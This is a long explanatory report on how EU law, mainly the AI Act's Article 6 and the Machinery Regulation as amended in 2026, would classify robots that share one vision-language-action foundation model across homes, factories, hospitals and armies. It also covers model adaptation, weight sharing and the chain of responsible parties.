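# Regulating robots by use when one foundation model runs in homes, factories and armies

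## Robot foundation models and risk tiers: the background

A robot foundation model is trained on broad data and can control several kinds of robot across many tasks. Before such models, engineers programmed an industrial robot for one job, such as picking or assembly, and reworked the program whenever the job or the hardware changed. Developers of foundation models instead train one set of parameters (the weights) that can control a humanoid, a wheeled base and a fixed arm. *What if robots could share the same brain?* (Wu, 2026) describes one such developer, Robbyant, a company under China's Ant Group, whose training data cover 20 robot configurations from 17 brands.

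Most AI and product-safety law sets duties by what a product is for, so toys, surgical tools and factory presses each have their own rules. A shared robot model can have a different purpose in each installation. The same model may fall under strict rules in a hospital, lighter ones in a home and different ones again in an army depot. Working out how these rules apply starts with how the models work, because that determines who has supplied or changed what.

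### How the model turns an instruction into a movement

Most current foundation models for robot arms and hands are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, divides the usual design into three parts. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a patch of the image. The backbone, a vision-language model already trained on images and text, processes those tokens together with the words of the instruction. An action module then converts the backbone's output and readings from the robot's joints into motor commands.

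A VLA issues commands in batches. *FoveaVLA* (2026) defines a VLA as a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓ), where oₜ is the images and joint readings at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and Aₜ = (aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H) is a "chunk" of H future commands. The controller can run the model again on fresh images after carrying out only the first few commands. *Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks* (2025) reports that π0, a well-known VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, produces 50 commands per chunk, at up to about 50 commands a second. At that top rate, a full chunk covers about a second of movement. If a child steps into the arm's path during that second, the commands already issued do not take account of the child, so another part of the robot, such as a force limit or a separate stop, has to.

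Early VLAs produced commands as text. They divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and wrote out the step numbers one token at a time, which is slow. Most newer ones use a small "action expert" trained by flow matching. Developers blend a demonstrated action chunk A with random noise ε as (1 − τ)ε + τA, for values of τ between 0 and 1, and train the module to predict A − ε, the direction from noise to demonstration. At run time, the module starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction for a handful of steps until it has a usable chunk. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) adds a third design, in which images, text and actions share one network with no separate action module. This matters legally as well as technically, because nobody can point to where the general-purpose part of such a model stops and the robot part begins.

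The backbone mostly contributes knowledge of objects and language that would be very expensive to collect with robots. Google's RT-2, an early VLA, could pick out the object "that could be used as a hammer", which no set of robot demonstrations had covered. A larger backbone also seems to improve physical skill. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only the backbone, keeping the action module's design, the demonstrations and the training budget fixed. The backbones ranged from models of 2 billion parameters to a 552-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights they left frozen. A real two-armed robot managed to plug in a charger in 4 trials in 10 with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 9 in 10 with the largest. It improved mainly at aligning and inserting the plug, and much less at reaching for it. On one set of simulated tasks, 10 demonstrations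 per task with the large backbone did slightly better than 50 with the small one (87.8% against 85.6%).

Ten trials is a small sample, and the DeepSeek model differs from the smaller ones in architecture as well as size, so the charger result alone would be weak evidence. But the large backbone also had the highest average on all four simulation benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A firm that has never trained a robot can therefore affect how well a robot handles objects. However, *Physical AI* cautions that knowledge from images and text does not supply the missing experience of contact and motion on an unfamiliar robot.

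### Fine-tuning and prompting

A buyer can adapt a VLA in two ways. One is fine-tuning, which is further training on data from a particular task, robot or site. The fine-tuner may update every weight, update selected parts, or use a method that needs less computation, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the construction study, the researchers froze the backbone and trained a light control module on top of it. All of these methods produce a new or changed set of parameters that an inspector could compare with the old one.

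Prompting a model does not change its weights. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a later Physical Intelligence model to accept prompts with far more than a one-line command. A prompt can include the next step of the task ("open the fridge door"), a generated picture of how the scene should look a moment later, and labels for the desired speed or quality. The model worked an espresso machine and folded laundry without any training specific to those tasks, and a person could talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer step by step.

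*Physical AI* makes the same engineering distinction. Changing the weights calls for version control and fresh tests of old skills, while adaptation through context need not change the model. A regulator who relied on this distinction would miss cases where a new prompt gives a robot a new job, and so perhaps a new legal category, without anyone modifying the model.

### The chain of parties

Several firms usually work on a foundation model between its first training run and its use in a robot in a hospital ward or a kitchen, and some of the people who end up around that robot chose none of those firms.

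- The backbone developer trains the general vision-language model.
- The robot-model developer adds an action module and robot data, and releases the VLA.
- The fine-tuner trains the VLA further for a task, a robot or a site.
- The robot manufacturer builds the body, with its motors, brakes and sensors.
- The integrator installs the robot among other equipment and sets its tools, speeds and limits.
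- The deployer uses the robot professionally, as a hospital or a factory does.
- The bystander is anyone within reach of the robot, or in view of its cameras, who had no part in buying or running it.

One firm can hold several of these roles. According to Wu, the robot maker Leju retrained Robbyant's LingBot-VLA 2.0 on data from its own KUAVO humanoids and launched the result for industrial work in August 2026 as KUAVO-VLA-1.0. This makes Leju both fine-tuner and manufacturer. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence is the robot-model developer and Google is the backbone developer, because π0.7 was built from Google's Gemma 3 model.

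The law uses fewer terms for these parties, and they do not correspond exactly to the engineering roles. The two central terms in the EU's AI Act, the main AI statute discussed here, are "provider" and "deployer". As *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the definitions, a provider is a party that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A manufacturer could therefore become the provider of a robot's AI system without having trained anything. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A family with a robot in the kitchen is therefore not a deployer, and nobody in the home obviously holds the duties that a hospital would owe as one. "Operator" has different meanings in factories and in the Act. In a factory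 it means whoever runs the machine, but in the Act it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the Act's definitions.

This vocabulary has no role for bystanders, yet a domestic robot may film visitors and neighbours without their consent, and it can hit them. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists unclear liability among the social risks of AI-driven robots. It gives the example of a highly autonomous robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ, where it is hard to say whom the patient should blame or how to collect damages.

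### Tiers by use, by capability, or by both

A use-based tier is a level of legal duty set by the purpose or setting in which someone uses a system. Under taxi licensing, for example, a car needs a licence to carry paying passengers but not to take the driver's children to school. A capability-based tier depends on what the system can do, or on a proxy for that. EU motorcycle licences work this way, with more powerful machines requiring a higher class of licence regardless of the trip. A hybrid scheme attaches some duties to the system itself and others to each use. For example, a car model must pass safety approval before anyone may sell it, and a taxi driver also needs a licence.

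The AI Act mainly regulates AI by how it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes rules on "specific uses of AI" and sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring; the ninth ban, on apps that make non-consensual intimate images, took effect in December 2026. High-risk systems are allowed but face the strictest rules. They include software that sorts job applications and AI used as a safety component in products, and the Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as one example. The third tier carries transparency duties. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note, explains that chatbot users must be able to tell they are not talking to a person, and that synthetic images must be marked. All other systems are minimal risk and carry no such duties.

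*ARC* (2026), a proposal for robot governance, notes that a robot's AI is high-risk only if it meets the criteria in Article 6 of the AI Act, and that working near people or in healthcare is not enough by itself. The Article 6 criteria recently changed for some products because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, amended the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules together.

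Alongside the four tiers, the Act has a separate track for general-purpose AI models, meaning models of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Legislators added this track after the first draft, as generative AI spread. Its duties fall on the model's provider, however the model is later used, and they increase for models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act defines partly by the amount of computation used in training. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a system is built on another firm's general-purpose model, the law applies to both the model and the system, and possibly to two firms with different duties. The Act therefore regulates both models and uses, but mainly uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes much the same combination: risk tiers, duties spread along the value chain, checks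 before sale, and additional obligations for model providers.

It makes sense to sort physical products by purpose because their danger depends heavily on where they work and who is near them. *Physical AI* proposes illustrative risk tiers, which have no legal force, that reflect this. An industrial robot behind tested guards goes in the low tier because people rarely come within its reach while it runs, even though a blow from it could be severe. A robot that helps to lift an elderly person goes in the high tier because the job requires close contact. A declared purpose also gives the maker something to test against. Conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets legal requirements, would have no natural end if the maker had to show that a machine was safe for every use.

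EU law calls a system's declared use its "intended purpose". Under the AI Act's definition, quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025), the provider specifies this purpose, including the setting and conditions of use. The concept comes from product-safety law, and LexisNexis finds it an awkward fit for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which has no single purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the purpose they declare. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is probably a harder case than a chatbot, because whoever writes the prompt chooses the task and the robot's body determines how much force is used.

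### The example model

A worked case makes these questions easier to handle. The model below does not exist, and all of its numbers are invented.

The example model is a VLA with 5 billion parameters. Its developer built it on another firm's backbone and trained it on 1 trillion tokens of robot data. The size is realistic, since π0.7 also has about 5 billion parameters, 4 billion of them in its backbone. The quantity of data is also roughly realistic. Robbyant trained on 60,000 hours of recordings of robots and people at work. A trillion tokens over 60,000 hours is about 4,600 tokens a second, roughly what three cameras would produce if each took six images a second at 250 tokens an image.

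| Setting | Machines | Hours a year each | Total hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 20,000 humanoids | 1,000 | 20 million |
| Factories | 2,000 arms | 4,000 | 8 million |
| Hospitals | 200 patient-handling robots | not set | not set |
| Army | 100 unarmed supply vehicles | not set | not set |

In the basic case, all 22,300 machines run identical weights and get their tasks from prompts. In a variation, a fleet has its own fine-tuned copy. Roughly nine in ten machines are in homes, where there is no deployer under the AI Act if the family runs the robot. Under 1% are in hospitals, and these are the ones that lift people who may be unable to move out of the way. The backbone developer may not know that any of these fleets exists. When all four fleets run the same weights, which party owes what to whom?

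## Establishing how much of the model is shared between settings

The example assumes identical weights in all 22,300 machines. In a real case someone has to check this, because developers use phrases like "one brain" for different arrangements. RoboticsTomorrow's *Skild AI Provides First Look at Its General-Purpose Robotic Brain* (2025) quotes Abhinav Gupta, president of the American robot-software company Skild AI, as saying that "the same brain can be adapted to different tasks and different robot morphologies". Adapting could mean prompting one model or fine-tuning a separate copy for each customer.

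### Identical weights, descendants and separate models

Robots with identical weights differ only in their prompts, bodies and surroundings. Fine-tuned models start from the same parent model, and further training changes each copy. Separate models may share an architecture or a training dataset, but they have no trained weights in common.

The distinction determines how far a finding about one robot, such as a hospital robot's failure to see a glass door, applies to another.

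| Arrangement | Evidence that would settle it | What the glass-door fault implies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Matching fingerprints of the weight files, and matching software settings | Every robot has the fault unless its cameras, prompts or site prevent it |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Training records that name the parent, the added data and the method | Other descendants probably have it, though fine-tuning may have removed it or made it worse |
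| Separate models | Training records that show different starting weights | A reason to test the other models |

The fingerprint in the first row is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the model file. The hash changes if any parameter changes, so two robots with the same hash have the same parameters. Different hashes do not rule out a shared model, since storing the same parameters at lower precision also changes the hash. If training records are missing, an inspector can compare the parameters directly. A fine-tuned model's parameters tend to stay numerically close to its parent's, while independent training runs usually start from different random numbers and end with parameters that are far apart.

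This comparison can mislead when two firms start from the same backbone. A rival VLA built on Google's Gemma 3, as π0.7 is, would look closely related to π0.7 even if its robot data and action module were entirely new. The inspector therefore has to ask about each part separately. According to FieldAI's *Field Foundation Models*, the American company's robot-control software has three layers, and only the lowest, which handles balance, walking and manipulation, is specific to the robot's body. A humanoid from one customer and a four-legged robot from another could have the same mission planner but different movement models.

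Compression makes it harder to distinguish a copy of a model from a descendant. Multiverse Computing shrank Physical Intelligence's π0.5 by 60% to fit on a small onboard computer. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists the compressed model at 30.8% on a benchmark where the original scored 20.5%. Even though the score improved, a difference that large means that tests of the original cannot replace tests of the compressed version.

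Robots running identical weights can behave differently because of the software around the model, and a record of the weights alone would not show the difference. In the π0.7 experiments, most robots carried out 50 commands a second, but the UR5e, a heavier industrial arm, carried out 20. The model predicted commands in chunks, and each robot executed 15 or 25 commands from a chunk before moving to a new prediction. This took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on the lighter robots and 0.75 to 1.25 seconds on the UR5e. If someone steps in front of the arm, the same model can therefore take two and a half times as long to respond on the UR5e, which also hits harder.

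Some customers don't hold a copy of the model, so they have no file to fingerprint. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers, and then send it camera images over the internet to get commands back. The company also says it can update the underlying models rapidly. Two robots that run the same version one day may run different versions the next, so the useful evidence is the company's log of which version served which robot and when. An inspector could also test two models from outside by giving them the same images and instruction, but would have to make both action modules start from the same random noise, because otherwise even identical models would produce different movements.

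### How far one set of weights can go

Physical Intelligence's models have moved from specialist versions towards a single set of weights, so a firm can now use one model for some jobs that once needed several. π0 (2024) and π0.5 (2025) could attempt many tasks, but specialist versions got the best results on difficult ones. For π*0.6, in late 2025, the company used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make separate specialists for jobs such as espresso, box building and laundry. Ai and colleagues then trained π0.7 partly on recordings of those specialists. Without further training for any one job, π0.7 roughly matched their success rates and completed more successful attempts per hour at box building and at folding mixed laundry.

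The same researchers tested whether a skill would carry over to a robot for which the model had no data on that skill. All of the company's recent models could set a table with a two-armed robot after training on other robots. π0.5 failed to transfer skills from the large UR5e arms to smaller ones, but π0.6 and π0.7 managed it. In the hardest test, the researchers had π0.7 fold a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e arms. Its folding data came mostly from light two-armed robots, and none came from the UR5e pair.

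The model succeeded 80% of the time and completed 85.6% of the task on average. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators each attempted the same task three times. They averaged 375 hours of practice across robots and had folded laundry with the lighter robots, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average.

These figures are less precise than they look. Thirty attempts cannot give a success rate of 80.6%, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. The number of attempts or the scoring must have differed slightly from the description. A rate of about 80% over 30 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of roughly 63% to 90%, and the paper does not report how many attempts the robot made. "Comparable to skilled people on their first tries" is a fair summary, but the data could not reveal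 a modest difference between the robot and those people.

π0.7's training data included UR5e arms doing other jobs and other arms folding shirts, so only the combination was new. A second model helped by generating the goal pictures in its prompts. The researchers also say that with so much training data they cannot be certain which tasks are truly new to the model. Still, the robot gripped the cloth from directly above, which nobody had demonstrated on it and which suits the UR5e's long arms. People operating the smaller robots had tilted the gripper.

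For a regulator, the important part is that the skill moved from light, cheap arms to heavy industrial ones. Ai and colleagues present this as a practical benefit, because demonstrations are harder to collect on heavy arms. A technical file that listed each robot's training tasks would not have mentioned shirt folding for the industrial robot.

Skild AI reports a different kind of transfer with S1, a model released in August 2026 that takes its instructions from a video of a person doing the job. The company's *Introducing S1* gives a success rate of 66% on unseen tasks from one video, against 9% for a model that took instructions in words. For this comparison, the company trained both kinds of model on the same data (up to 100,000 hours), with the same computing budget and the same architecture except for the part that reads the prompt.

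Both figures are average success rates per step, not per completed job, and a person stepped in after each failure so the robot could try the next step. If every step had a 66% chance of success and the steps were independent, a robot would complete a five-step job unaided about one time in eight. The true rate could be well above or below that, because real steps vary in difficulty and S1 often retries after a mistake. The company does not report the number of tasks or attempts.

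The 9% is also a weak guide to what written instructions can do in general, because it comes from a model that Skild AI trained for this comparison and tested on its own tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for π0.7 on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, with words and generated images as prompts. The two companies define "unseen" and "success" differently, so these results can't be used to rank S1 against π0.7. On familiar tasks, with only 1,000 hours of training data, Skild AI's language model did better than its video model (53% against 43%), but the video model overtook it as the data grew.

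Two separate Skild AI models had the same training data and almost the same design, but one succeeded seven times as often as the other on unfamiliar work. A regulator who took the similar design and shared data as evidence that the models would behave alike would have been badly wrong.

A third set of results is for GR00T 2, a robot model that the chip company NVIDIA announced on 9 November 2026. GR00T 2 predicts what the cameras will see next as well as how the robot should move, so NVIDIA could train it on ordinary videos of people, which contain no motor commands. The training data included about 403,000 hours of such video and only 23,500 hours of people operating robots remotely. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese site Huxiu, reports a test on 50 tasks that the robot had never done. GR00T 2 averaged 40% with no demonstrations and 95% with five for each task. In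 a chemistry test, it learned from human demonstrations alone to line a funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and it succeeded 65% of the time.

Together, the results make it plausible that one set of weights could serve a home, a factory and a hospital. But they all come from the developers, and most involve tasks where a failure means a crumpled shirt or a spilled drink. None involves a task like lifting a patient, where a failure could injure someone.

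### Where these models are on sale, and on what terms

Commercial use is already wide but uneven. Construction companies are prominent among FieldAI's customers, and the Japanese builder Kajima announced a full-scale deployment in November 2026. FieldAI says its software runs at hundreds of sites on three continents, and its list of industries also includes energy, mining, agriculture and "Federal". "Federal" could cover civilian agencies as well as the armed forces, so it does not establish that the armed forces use the same software. Because FieldAI's whole system runs on the robot with no cloud connection, anyone checking whether a building site and a power station had the same weights would need the files from both, or FieldAI's release records.

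Skild AI sells mainly to industry. Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, reports hundreds of its robots in factories, and the company says S1 is already at work with commercial partners. Physical Intelligence is at an earlier stage. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, cites a Bloomberg report that it had no revenue as of October 2026, two weeks after it opened its models to outside developers in a trial. One partner in that trial runs a driverless wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah, and others work in dairy farming, commercial kitchens and manufacturing.

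Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* calls the model "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". Version 2, in July 2026, could control a humanoid's whole body, but *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) notes that its dexterity still lagged. Version 2.5 followed in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. By contrast, the humanoid maker Figure introduced its Helix model in February 2025 for its own robots, and a company that does this can know every machine that runs its weights.

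NVIDIA's strategy is closer to the opposite. The NVIDIA GEAR Team's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* presents an earlier model in the series as open-weight and permissively licensed. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company's own announcement, includes GR00T 2 among its "open robotics technologies". NVIDIA planned to publish the GR00T 2 weights in December 2026, but as of mid-November it had not announced the licence, according to *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026). Its terms will affect who may use the model and for what, but they will do much less to help NVIDIA find out who has used it, because a firm can download open weights, fine-tune them and install them without telling anyone.

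Access through a hosted service makes tracing much easier because the developer handles every request. Physical Intelligence put π0 and π0.5 on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it now offers its latest models through a hosted service. It should be able to list the robots that use the newer models, but probably not those that use the older ones.

Companies can share a supplier without sharing a model. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists FieldAI and Skild AI among the partners that use NVIDIA's robotics technologies, but these include simulators and test suites as well as models, and both companies build their own models. NVIDIA has also released 100,000 hours of first-person human video. If two companies trained separate models on it, both models could inherit the same gaps, such as too few scenes with wheelchairs, without sharing any parameters.

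The most general case may be a model that nobody built for robots. 易 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a set of two-armed robot tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a different robot benchmark. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision, compared with roughly an eighth of a second for a fast version of GR00T 2, so it could not react to a person walking past. If that delay shrinks, the same model could control a factory robot and answer questions in an office.

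### What it costs to move to a new setting

When a robot's legal tier depends on its use, part of the work of moving it to another tier is adapting the model to the new use. Reported figures for this adaptation range from minutes to months of work.

| What the adapter supplies | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Written or spoken prompts (π0.7) | No new robot data | 60–80% success on unseen tasks or pairings |
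| One video of a person (S1) | 11 minutes from the start of recording to the robot's first attempt, in one test | 66% of steps, with human help after failures |
| Five demonstrations (GR00T 2) | Under 3 minutes of data | 95% success |
| About 380 demonstrations (Skild AI's language model) | 50–100 hours | Equal to S1 with one video |
| 2,000 demonstrations (the same model) | Roughly 260–530 hours | 86% of steps |

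The hours for 380 demonstrations come from The Rundown AI, and the last row scales them up in proportion. Skild AI estimated the 380 figure by interpolating between the numbers of demonstrations it had tested.

The figures of three minutes and 50 hours don't conflict, because the jobs were very different. Five demonstrations in under three minutes means about half a minute each. Skild AI's figures work out at 8 to 16 minutes per demonstration, which fits jobs that run for up to ten minutes. Adding a short task takes little demonstration time, but adding a long one still takes a lot unless prompting works.

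Adapting a model to a new robot body takes more work than adapting it to a new task. 易 notes that GR00T 2 still needs general movement data from the target robot before it can use demonstrations from people or other machines. For an earlier Skild AI model, NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* reports 60–80% task performance "within hours of data collection". Almond, one of Physical Intelligence's early customers, spent four days repeatedly training and testing before its robot could smooth the edges of small machined parts.

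Suppose the 200 hospital robots in the example need a new ten-minute routine, and assume for illustration that an operator with a robot costs $50 an hour. Collecting 380 demonstrations would cost $2,500 to $5,000. Collecting 2,000 would cost about $13,000 to $26,000, or $65 to $130 for each robot in the fleet. A video prompt would take a few minutes of somebody's time and leave the model's weights unchanged. None of these costs would discourage a hospital from giving its robots a new job.

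Testing whether the robot is reliable enough takes far longer than the 11 minutes it took to add the skill. To show with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes an attempt. NVIDIA says that most industrial robots need more data, retraining and validation for each new product, process or layout, and presents S1 as a way to avoid the retraining. The robot would still need validation, but a hospital in a hurry could easily skip it because the robot will already appear to work.

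### Reasons to expect less sharing in practice

Developers' accounts of their sales suggest that modified descendants of a model are currently more common than identical copies. Tutova sums up Gupta's view as a breakthrough that will arrive "one deployment at a time". Physical Intelligence says that robotic construction, surgery or warehouse work each "requires an entire company", and it designed its service to let customers fine-tune its models. Its early partners all went through much the same cycle of collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot and using the failures to decide what to collect next. After several rounds, a wheel loader and a kitchen robot share a parent model but have quite different weights.

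Heavy fine-tuning may make the parent model unimportant. Skild AI cites research from 2026 in which models trained from scratch matched fine-tuned foundation models once there was enough data for the task. Skild AI sells an alternative to fine-tuning, so it has an interest in this result. The result also concerns peak performance, and a fine-tuned model could perform the same as one trained from scratch on ordinary attempts while still carrying a rare fault from its parent. But it is a good reason not to assume that every fine-tuned model behaves like its parent.

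The case for using one model everywhere is weakest for homes. π0.7 followed instructions much better than its predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. This is encouraging, but six rooms are a small sample of the world's homes. π0.7's success rate often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks, but was 60–80% on unfamiliar ones. If each of the example's 20,000 home robots tried one unfamiliar task a day at those rates, together they would fail 4,000 to 8,000 times daily. Most failures would be harmless, but the evidence does not yet support a fleet of that size. The full title of Tutova's article includes the qualification that the robots' big moment is "just not in your home yet".

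The parts that stop a robot from hurting someone are also mostly outside the shared model. Boston Dynamics uses NVIDIA's technology in its Atlas humanoid, and The Robot Report describes AI models that run together with Boston Dynamics' own controllers, which govern the movement of the body and hands. Emergency stops, force limits and the light beams that halt a machine when someone crosses them also belong to a particular robot or site. A factory arm may have all of them, and a home robot only a force limit. If both ran identical weights, they could issue the same bad command, and whether anyone got hurt would depend on equipment that the model's developer did not supply and may never have seen.

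## Classifying each robot by its use under EU law

EU law classifies an AI system in a particular product, for the purpose its provider declares, rather than the robot's model weights. The example's home, factory and hospital robots must therefore each be classified separately. The army's supply vehicles fall outside the AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

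A robot can enter the Act's high-risk tier by two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate for safety, and Article 6(2) covers sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the first route in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets the old and new wording side by side. Under the amended text, a classifier can take the questions in this order:

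1. Is the robot a product under one of the laws in Annex I of the AI Act? If not, go to question 5.
2. Is that law in Section A or Section B of the annex? In Section A, the AI Act's own duties apply to a high-risk system. In Section B, the duties come through the product law.
3. Is the AI a safety component of the robot, or a regulated product in its own right? If neither, go to question 5.
4. Does the product law require an outside assessment before sale? If it does, the AI is high-risk under Article 6(1).
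5. Does the AI also have a use listed in Annex III, such as managing workers? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless a narrow exemption applies.

Classification depends on the intended purpose, so the provider has to settle that first. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A firm that advertised the example model for any robot in any job would have trouble arguing later that it never intended the model for use in hospitals.

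These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published for consultation in May 2026, two months before the amendments became law. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But they contain far more worked examples than the Act does.

### Which product law covers the robot

Annex I lists laws, not products. They cover machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things.

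A factory arm is machinery under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The regulation defines a machine as linked parts with a drive system, at least one of which moves, "joined together for a specific application". A general-purpose robot has no single application, but it probably still counts as a machine, since the definition also covers a machine that lacks only the software for its application, and any maker will name some applications in the instructions. An arm sold without a tool or a task may instead be "partly completed machinery", in which case the integrator who turns it into a working machine has to assess the result.

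The home humanoid is harder to classify. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description. A humanoid that cooks, carries shopping and climbs stairs might be a household appliance, or it might be a machine used in a home. If it is an appliance with Wi-Fi, it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is listed in Annex I. An appliance with no radio would fall under the Low Voltage Directive, which is not listed there, so Article 6(1) could not apply to it.

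The hospital robot's classification depends on how its maker describes its purpose. EU law treats a device as medical if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and compensating for an injury or disability is one such purpose. A robot sold for lifting patients who cannot move is therefore probably a medical device, but the same robot is machinery if it is sold for moving linen.

### What the move to Section B changed

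Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A, along with toys and medical devices. A provider of a high-risk system in Section A must meet the AI Act's own requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union moved machinery to Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all of the AI Act. The parts that still apply are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on testing in real conditions, and some final provisions, several of which carry AI requirements into the product laws. A factory robot's AI can therefore still be classified as "high-risk" under the Act, but that classification no longer triggers the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

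Those duties are meant to return through machinery law. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block, to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, but adds that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

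### Whether a model that moves an arm is a safety component

The same law rewrote the test in question 3. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A vision system that stops a robot arm when somebody walks into its work area meets the first condition, but a VLA that packs boxes does not, because its purpose is packing.

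On the second half, the new paragraphs of Article 6 seem to conflict. Article 6(1a) excludes AI "solely used for non-safety related aspects of" automation, convenience, performance optimisation and a few similar functions. A robot maker could argue that this describes a VLA exactly, since automation is all it does. But "notwithstanding" 6(1a), Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

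Article 6(1b) governs a VLA that moves an arm beside a person, because the word "notwithstanding" gives it priority if the two paragraphs conflict. They may not conflict, since moving a metal gripper within reach of someone's head is hard to describe as a non-safety-related aspect of automation.

The European Commission's draft supports this reading with similar cases. AI that times a lift's doors is a safety component if a malfunction could injure a passenger, even if its only purpose is efficiency. AI that decides where a farm machine sprays chemicals is also a safety component, even if the maker's aim is to use less of the chemical, because a mistake could endanger people nearby.

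What remains open is when a failure "would endanger" somebody. The draft asks for more than a theoretical possibility, and it looks at the product as designed. Its example is a household gas appliance with AI that improves combustion. The AI is a safety component if the appliance's design lets a malfunction produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. Applied to the example model, this approach gives different answers for different installations:

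- Behind a fence with a gate that cuts the power, the worst command the VLA can issue moves the arm through empty space. The VLA is probably not a safety component.
- At a shared workbench with a force limit, the arm cannot crush anyone, but the force limit has no information about what is in the gripper. If it could be a knife or a pan of hot oil, the VLA is a safety component.
- In a patient lift, even stopping can be dangerous, because the patient may be in mid-air. It is hard to design protective equipment that makes every VLA error harmless, so the VLA is almost certainly a safety component.

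These answers assume that the fence and the force limit count in the classification. If the test were instead what the VLA could do without any protective equipment, nearly every model that drives a strong arm would qualify. The draft's references to the "product context" and to system architecture support counting these protections, at least where they work independently of the model. A stop that relied on the same VLA to notice the person should not count, because one failure would disable both the model and the stop.

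The amendments also treat damage to property oddly. The definition covers failures that endanger property, but 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose a robot arm handles silicon wafers in a sealed room, and a bad command could destroy a million dollars' worth without any risk to people. If 6(1a) excludes the system as automation, 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion.

### Why a safety component may still not be high-risk

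Article 6(1) places a robot's AI in the high-risk tier only if it is a safety component and the product law also requires an outside assessment. Most robots don't meet the second condition.

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which is unrelated to Annex I of the AI Act, lists categories of machine that need special assessment procedures. A notified body (an independent assessor authorised by a member state) must be involved in assessing machines in Part A. For machines in Part B, which include many woodworking saws and metal presses, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The manufacturer always assesses other machines alone.

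The choice of procedure in Part B does not affect a machine's tier under the AI Act. The European Commission's draft treats mandatory use of official standards as equivalent to an outside assessment, so a Part B machine with an AI safety component would be high-risk whichever procedure its maker chose. Under Recital 20, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the amending law, makers of high-risk products can likewise still use self-assessment where the product law allows it.

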